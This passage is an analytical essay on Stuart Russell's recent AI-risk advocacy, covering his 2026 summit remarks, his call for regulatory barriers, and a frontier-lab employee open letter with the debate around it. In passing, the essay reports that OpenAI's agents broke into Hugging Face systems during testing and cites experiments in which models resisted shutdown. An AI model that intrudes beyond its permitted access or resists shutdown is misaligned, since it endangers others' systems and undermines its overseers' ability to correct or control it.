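Russell warned that a system could meet the basic safety requirements and still be dangerous. The rule against breaking into computers covers what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face three years later. But those agents were in a test environment, and a duty to withdraw a product from the market does little about a system still in testing.

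He also became president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit there. A year later he attended another summit, in Delhi. According to Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026), he said he had come because it would help if every government understood the problem.

In Delhi he again compared AI with nuclear power. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him saying that European nuclear plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million per year, while some AI companies put the risk of extinction at 10–20% and some of their engineers put it at 60 or 70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". If he meant that standard, the arithmetic is wrong, because a 20% risk is 2 million times the limit and even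 certain extinction would be only 10 million times the limit. The percentages are also personal guesses about a whole technology, whereas engineers calculate the annual failure risk of a particular plant. His point holds without the exaggeration, since no regulator would license a power plant whose builders gave it a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling for the industry to pace its progress. Russell told NDTV that merely slowing down was like driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that a company could pass only after showing its system had the necessary safety properties. He believed Amodei was really asking for this too.

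As long as nobody can say what a company would have to show, such a requirement would stop the most capable systems. In *Human Compatible*, Russell disliked the idea of banning human-level AI and thought a ban would be unenforceable. He still doesn't want a permanent ban, but the requirement he now supports would work like a ban until safety research catches up. Researchers who suspected that talk of risk would lead to restrictions on their work were therefore partly right.

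Russell doesn't state in any of these statements why he turned to governments, but his Senate testimony comes close. In a note, he says that assistance games are far from developed enough to be a template governments could require companies to follow. He expected people to develop provably beneficial AI eventually, but wrote that until then "only regulation and a pervasive culture of safety can prevent serious harm". His interview with AFP suggests another reason. If the heads of AI companies already understand the danger and can't act alone, explaining it to them again would achieve little.

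Russell still blames the standard model and still uses King Midas to explain why, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (October 2026). He regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable.

His way of talking to the public has changed more. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* he says that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct" and might find a way to turn off the sun for a few days. In 2019 he had insisted that the coffee robot needed no such instinct. The experiments in which models resisted shutdown don't show that they have one. A researcher who first met Russell's argument in this interview could correctly raise LeCun and Zador's old objection about instincts, which didn't apply to his 2019 argument.

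### "Pacing the Frontier"

The statement Lariviere signed appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The employees argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control them. Society may then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the field. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

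The employees' grounds differ from Russell's. They don't mention fixed objectives or any other fault in how the field defines AI, and their fear is closer to Good's intelligence explosion. Their case depends on speed and competition, whereas Russell's diagnosis would apply even if AI advanced slowly. Some signatories certainly knew his diagnosis, since Anca Dragan and Micah Carroll have both written papers with him. But one can accept it and still think the race to build AI is the most urgent problem.

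The signatories don't represent everyone in the industry. Anthropic employed nearly half of the first 1,134, and according to a count reprinted in the newsletter, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division. They also disagreed about the danger. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, one wrote that the current pace wasn't yet dangerous, while another called building machines smarter than humans without international controls "insane and suicidal".

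Russell told NDTV that the signatories were saying "very much the same thing" as researchers who had resigned over the threat to humanity. Many signatories may believe that, but the text they signed doesn't mention extinction. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the wording is deliberately ambiguous, so that people could sign without accepting a particular view of the risk.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the ambiguity went too far. He called the statement "softpedaling" and objected to its opening, which says AI could help create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He also thought most readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while many signatories meant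 the end of humanity.

Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but defended the statement on the grounds that fewer people would have signed a stronger one. His defence is convincing if the main purpose was to show employees that their rivals shared their concern. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing, and for that purpose many names matter more than a complete argument. But the US government is also an audience, and officials who take the mild wording at face value may underestimate how worried some signatories are.
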